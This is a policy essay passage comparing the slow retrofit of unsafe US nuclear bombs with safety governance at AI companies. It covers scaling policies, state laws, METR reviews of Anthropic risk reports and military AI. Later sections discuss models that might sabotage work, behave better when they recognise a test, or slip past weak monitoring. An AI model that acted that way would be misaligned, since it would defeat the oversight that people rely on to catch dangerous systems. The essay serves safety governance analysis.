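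Some officials honestly disagreed about the risk, as Harold Smith did. This explains well why officials hesitated to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on retrofits. It doesn't explain as well the delays after they agreed, as with the B28 retrofit, which Smith seems to have wanted done faster.

### Did the engineers go about it badly?

Moe thought the engineers had made mistakes. He said their briefings were frightening but did not dwell enough on how serious the risk had been at Goldsboro. He also found it "hard to imagine somebody less subtle than Bob" Peurifoy. Richard Brodie, the former fighter pilot, could tell a Pentagon audience much the same things as Moe and have people agree, while Moe "just got chewed up". Sandia had a history of being tactless with officers. The National Security Archive notes that Sandia's staff had called environmental sensing devices "goofproofers" when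 explaining them to the military, and that Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

Moe's more important criticism was that the engineers had briefed the wrong people. He said General Graves "wouldn't have been one of my choices" in 1974. Moe would have gone to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, or to its staff. This approach had worked in the 1960s, when the Joint Committee worked with the laboratories and the White House to have permissive action links fitted to existing weapons in Europe, despite strong military opposition. The option would have been available only until 1977, when Congress abolished the committee.

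A list in Peurifoy's papers of officials briefed at Sandia gives some support to Moe's view. It shows a burst of visits in 1975, but nobody for 1976 and one person each for 1977 and 1978. It then shows about five people a year until 1987, and 22 in 1988. The first elected politicians on the list, two members of the House Armed Services Committee, came in January 1988, more than thirteen years after Fowler's letter. The list omits briefings in Washington, so it may understate how active the engineers were.

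Telling Congress did not guarantee success either. The retrofits remained underfunded after Sandia's president testified in 1980. But his testimony was about a budget request. A senator might have reacted differently if shown a photograph of a burning B-52 and told that bombs of the same type were still on alert elsewhere.

Peurifoy told Schlosser several times that he wished he had been braver. Moe doubted that resigning and campaigning from outside would have worked better. Peurifoy would have lost his security clearance and, with it, his authority to sign off on new weapons. He did have options short of resigning, such as asking people he knew in Washington for help.

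### Matthew Meselson's campaign

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, used contacts of this kind against biological weapons. He learned about the American programme in the early 1960s and began lobbying against it, and President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969. Meselson said he had planned the campaign like an experiment. He decided that only the President could stop the programme, worked out who would advise the President, and went to see those people and their deputies.

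Meselson's short papers for the White House made the best case for and against each option. While Nixon was deciding whether to give up toxins as well, Meselson repeated a newspaper's question about how a president could "renounce typhoid only to embrace botulism". Meselson understood from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that this argument about the President's credibility settled the matter.

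Meselson had large advantages over the safety engineers. He was a famous scientist with a university post, and he knew Kissinger because they had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard. By his own account the military had never much liked biological weapons, whereas Strategic Air Command relied on its bombs. Nixon could also end a weapons programme with one decision, while a retrofit needs money from Congress year after year.

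That last difference applies to only half of what Fowler asked for. The Secretary of Defense could have taken the old weapons off alert with a single order, as Cheney eventually did, so Meselson's method suited that request well. The engineers had a possible route to Kissinger through Moe, who had worked under him at the White House, but Moe doubted that Peurifoy would have thought to ask. The engineers put most of their effort into showing that the hardware was dangerous, and less into working out who could act on the evidence and what would persuade that person.

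### What organisational research adds

Research on accidents in dangerous industries offers two rival accounts of how organisations handle risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises his argument as a prediction of catastrophe in systems whose parts interact in "complex and tightly coupled" ways. In such a system, one failure spreads to others before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow blamed some other disasters on serious management failures.

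Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and others took a more hopeful view. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), they studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid avoid accidents, and called them "high reliability organizations". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists traits that such organisations share, including a strategic priority on safety, backup systems, constant training and a culture of vigilance. People on the spot make many decisions, but they share goals set at the centre.

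Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two accounts against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard case for Perrow's account, since there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. But Sagan found many close calls, and he thought Perrow's account fitted them better. One was the crash of a B-52 near Thule in 1968. The bomber had been circling there to watch over the base's early-warning radar and help prevent a false alarm. If one of its bombs had detonated, commanders in the United States might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, because they could have lost contact with the base and received signs of a nuclear explosion.

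Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from close calls when their leaders have other interests to protect. This part of his argument is the most relevant to the old bombs. Perrow's theory explains why Sandia could not foresee every accident, but by 1974 the engineers had identified the hazard and knew how to reduce it. The long delay after that looks more like a failure of management than a "normal accident".

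After 1968, Sandia had several of the traits on the reliability school's list. It put two strong links in each new weapon, and by Stevens's count Spray passed on his knowledge of safety to more than 10,000 people over his career. But the weapons programme as a whole lacked shared goals, another trait on the list. Strategic Air Command cared most about whether its bombers could take off in time, while Sandia's safety staff cared most about what would happen if a bomber burned.

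The programme also had nobody clearly accountable for the decision to keep old bombs on alert. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes high-reliability organisations as spreading responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for decisions. Two departments, three laboratories and several committees shared responsibility for the old bombs. In the early 1960s President Kennedy had made the Defense Department responsible for resolving safety problems with weapons in its custody, with the AEC in a lesser role, but nobody had to sign an approval to keep an old bomb on alert for another year.

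### Which explanation fits best?

Divided responsibility and this lack of any required decision together fit most of the record. New weapons got ENDS because someone had to approve them. The B53 retrofit went quickly because the Air Force wanted the bomb back on alert. When no one had to approve leaving a weapon unchanged, officials could commission another study or pass a letter to someone else. Moe called it a case of "bureaucracies stumbling over each other". He thought the changes might have come sooner if the AEC had kept its earlier strength. But Graves had Sandia's briefing for months before the AEC closed and did little with it.

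The explanation is weaker for the period after July 1989, when Cheney knew about the SRAM-A and could have acted alone. He may have been reluctant to give up the missiles before seeing a study's results, and he was under little public pressure until May 1990.

This account could be wrong if records that are still secret show that an earlier Secretary of Defense received a full briefing on the weapons in Fowler's letter and deliberately kept them on alert. The main cause would then be a judgement that readiness was worth the risk. The annual safety reports to the President from the late 1970s and early 1980s would be a good place to look, because Sandia contributed to them. Divided responsibility would also be a much weaker explanation if another nuclear power gave one ministry full control of its weapons and still took just as long to fix a known hazard.

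## What does the episode suggest about safety staff in AI programmes?

In an online debate about whether political and military elites would handle AI well, one commenter posted long extracts from Schlosser's *Command and Control*. The extracts described Peurifoy's campaign, the Fowler letter, and drug use among troops in charge of nuclear weapons. The commenter added almost no argument, but presumably meant them as evidence against trusting the elites. Other people who work on catastrophic risks have drawn a more hopeful lesson from the same events, that a few persistent insiders can make a dangerous technology safer.

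The record partly supports both lessons. Senior officials left a known hazard in place for more than fifteen years, but the people who found it and designed the remedy were insiders too. Neither lesson helps much in deciding how an AI company should divide authority. These writers did not make the comparisons below with particular companies and laws.

### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the company's periodic risk reports and any model development or release plans that depend on those reports. The officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and this person's approval is the closest equivalent to Peurifoy's signature. However, the procedure sets no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

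In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, also had a large part in building the models. That need not be a weakness, since a lot depends on who holds the job, as it did at Sandia. Peurifoy was running weapon development there when he refused to sign for weapons without ENDS.

Old bombs stayed on alert because nobody had to approve leaving them as they were, and the policy partly closes that gap for AI models. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, including old ones, and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. Under a similar rule, even with reports only every six months, Secretaries of Defense would have had to sign off on the SRAM-A about thirty times between Fowler's letter and June 1990. They might have signed every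 time, but they would have known about the problem.

However, Anthropic can release a model without waiting for the next risk report, though it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the risks are significantly higher than before.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up an important promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

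Strategic Air Command could have made much the same argument about the Soviet Union. The argument is serious, but it is hard to check and convenient for whoever makes it, so Anthropic's policy includes a sensible safeguard. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally learn of a risk report after the two executives have approved it. But if the argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. The exemption for essential missions in Fowler's letter had no such check.

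OpenAI's rules gave its board a clearer power to intervene. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with state officials that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model.

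The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied more on internal review bodies. Once a model reached a dangerous level of capability, its developers had to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, before releasing it. Google also aimed to tell government authorities if a model posed a serious danger to the public that the company had not dealt with.

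OpenAI's advisers are in roughly Stanley Spray's position, since they can recommend but not order, while Anthropic's officer is closer to Peurifoy. The three documents contain little about whom the safety researchers report to, although Spray thought designers listened to him because of his own reporting line. The companies can also rewrite most of these rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, although the board has to approve each change. The July version was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

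A recent delay in AI training came from a company's chief executive. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

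Like Cheney's order of June 1990, the announcement shows how quickly a senior person can stop something once he wants to, but not whether the safety staff could have made him stop it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may therefore tolerate a short delay, though one day's price is weak evidence and the shares had been trading for only eleven days.

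### How does dissent reach the board?

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate. The company promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

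This is better protection than Fowler had, but he might not have been able to use it. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the reporting policy covers suspected noncompliance with the scaling policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Fowler's complaint was that the requirements themselves were out of date, not that anyone had breached them.

An Anthropic employee with a complaint like Fowler's would do better to comment on a draft risk report. The company must invite internal criticism of each draft and pass it to the two executives, then to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees must be able to read the unredacted final report, so a critic would have many informed colleagues. But the board and the Trust usually see the criticism only after the executives have decided.

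### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to an employee in Fowler's position. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, and they don't have to show that the company broke a rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their directors and officers every quarter.

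California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Peurifoy would have valued such a duty, since in the mid-1970s the armed services stopped telling him about accidents. However, the reports go to the state, not to safety staff at other companies, whose models might have the same fault. From 2027 the office is supposed to publish an anonymised summary each year, which will help those staff, though slowly.

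New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cuts the general reporting deadline to 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act*, in the trade publication The Paypers (2026), reports that the law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish safety frameworks. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its executives would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public penalty.

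Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company did what it promised, but will have more trouble judging whether the promises were good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related objection to the current enthusiasm for auditing AI companies, which is that the companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so there may be little to audit.

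These laws rely mainly on disclosure. They would make it harder for a company to keep a warning to itself, but SB 53 does not require a state official to approve a model before release. In that respect it resembles Fowler's letter more than Peurifoy's signature. Amodei has proposed going further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and the power to block models whose safety measures lag behind their capabilities.

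### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. In May, it published a review of the February risk report's section on models that automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR found that the section did not support its own conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The October review dealt with another section, from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that a model with access to important systems might pursue its own aims and sabotage people's work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, not that training or safeguards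 had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring and had no way to correct that view. Drell's panel did something similar in 1990, when it published its general conclusions but kept its findings on individual weapons secret. Readers have to trust the reviewers in both cases, so it matters a good deal how free the reviewers were.

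Jurkovic and colleagues had limited formal independence. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, so they were like a visitor to Sandia who had read about the burned circuit boards but not seen any.

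METR had much wider access for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a company can cross the threshold for automated research if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. The policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

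- a normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times
- a year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81 times

METR published a companion study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The terms of the work did let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

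Five days later Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though it cited expected rather than observed progress. It may have been about to say so anyway. Even so, Sandia's engineers never got an official answer to a warning within a week. For models above the threshold, the policy also requires Anthropic to have an outsider review any risk report with significant redactions. The Trust must approve the reviewer, who can publish anything except confidential information.

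Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. A reviewer who has seen inside several companies can tell which has the weakest safeguards, much as Kidder could tell which weapons were least safe by grading them all on one scale.

### Military AI

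Military AI is closer to the nuclear case, because the armed forces hold the finished system and have their own reasons for wanting it ready. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so a later Secretary can change it without asking Congress.

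The second review comes at the same point as Peurifoy's signature, just before a weapon enters service, when people are waiting for an approval. The directive also calls for new tests if a system's behaviour changes later, for instance through machine learning. That is an improvement on the 1970s, but it doesn't cover a weapon like the B28, which stayed the same while people learned more about its dangers.

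The Pentagon's operational test office has a firmer legal basis. A major weapon programme can't go into full production until the office's director has told Congress whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the office cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The director's legal duty didn't change, but the smaller office must examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The safety committee that Watkins won in 1989 lost influence in a similar way, as the departments sent increasingly junior people to it.

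Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disputed whether a supplier could limit military use of its product. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March.

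Donald Cotter reportedly said in 1974 that the stockpile belonged to the Defense Department, and the Pentagon reasoned the same way in 2026. The argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But Sandia was part of a system in which a second government agency shared responsibility for judging safety. Anthropic had only a contract, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. If the government wants a second opinion on the safety of military AI, it will probably have to give the job to another public body.

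War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear launch where AI is involved in command and control. It takes the idea from the regulation of civil nuclear power, but Walske's limits of 1968 are a closer precedent. Those limits were more useful for designing new weapons than for judging old ones. A limit on accidental launches would probably have the same mixed effect, since designers could aim for it but officials might refuse to restrict an existing system until someone had estimated its risk.

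### Where the comparison breaks down

Fowler proposed ten years for retrofitting bombs, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every user at once. Most of the objections about kits, factory time and aircraft wiring therefore don't apply to hosted models, and a company that leaves a known fault in such a model has a weaker excuse than the Air Force had.

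Being able to fix a fault quickly helps little if nobody has noticed it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, highlights a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen requests for dangerous material. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological weapons, and the company did not notice it for eleven months.

Some AI systems are at least as hard to recall as a bomb. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. The developer can't know where every copy is, whereas the Air Force knew where its B28s were. A model inside military equipment may run on a closed network that its maker can't reach, so an update would need the customer's cooperation, as retrofitting a bomb did. For both kinds of system, safety staff have most of their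 influence before release, as Peurifoy did.

Replacing old systems also affects safety differently in AI. New nuclear weapons were safer than old ones, so the stockpile became safer as old weapons were retired, even when officials ignored Sandia's advice about those weapons. New AI models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, which can make them more dangerous. An AI company that waits for the next model to solve a safety problem may therefore face a worse one.

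The largest difference is in the evidence that safety staff can gather. Sandia's engineers could burn a circuit board and see what happened, and a weak link melts at the same temperature whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

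Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on this. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely". Four supporting claims lead to that rating, and each of them describes the danger only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It is reasonable to combine several pieces of moderate evidence into a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that two tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten:

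- if the tests fail independently: 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100
- if the model recognises both as tests whenever it recognises one: 1 in 10

Sandia's one-in-a-million figure depended on the same assumption of independence, which the engineers made safer by using two different kinds of strong link. AI developers can also use different kinds of test, such as observing a model's behaviour and examining its internal workings, but they know much less about whether the same model could defeat both. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

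The argument from limited capability is easier to defend, because a model that cannot carry out serious sabotage is safe in that respect whatever its aims. Removable capsules made the first atomic bombs safe in storage in much the same way, but only until designers moved to sealed weapons. The argument from capability will stop working when models become capable enough. METR relied mainly on this argument in October, so its reassurance may not hold for many more models.

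### Acting without a number

For the next few years, AI safety staff will often have to report that nobody can predict what a system will do. Sandia's engineers had to do the same. The Safeguard missile is probably the most useful precedent for AI safety staff, because the Army accepted a stricter handling rule without waiting for an estimate of the chance of a detonation.

An AI company can do something similar by limiting what a model has access to, or by requiring a person to approve its more dangerous actions. These limits are easy to impose and to lift if better evidence emerges. But a model with less access does less useful work, and the people who lose that work will ask how large the risk is. Robert Barker asked the same question about the SRAM-A, and the missile stayed on alert for months while analysts looked for an answer.

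Anthropic recommends that AI developers bear the burden of making "a strong argument" that a system will not cause a catastrophe. Drell's panel wanted a similar rule for anyone who proposed to field a weapon. If AI companies adopt this rule, they should also settle in advance what restrictions apply while the argument is incomplete. Fowler asked for such restrictions in 1974, but they depended on a decision that no official had to make.
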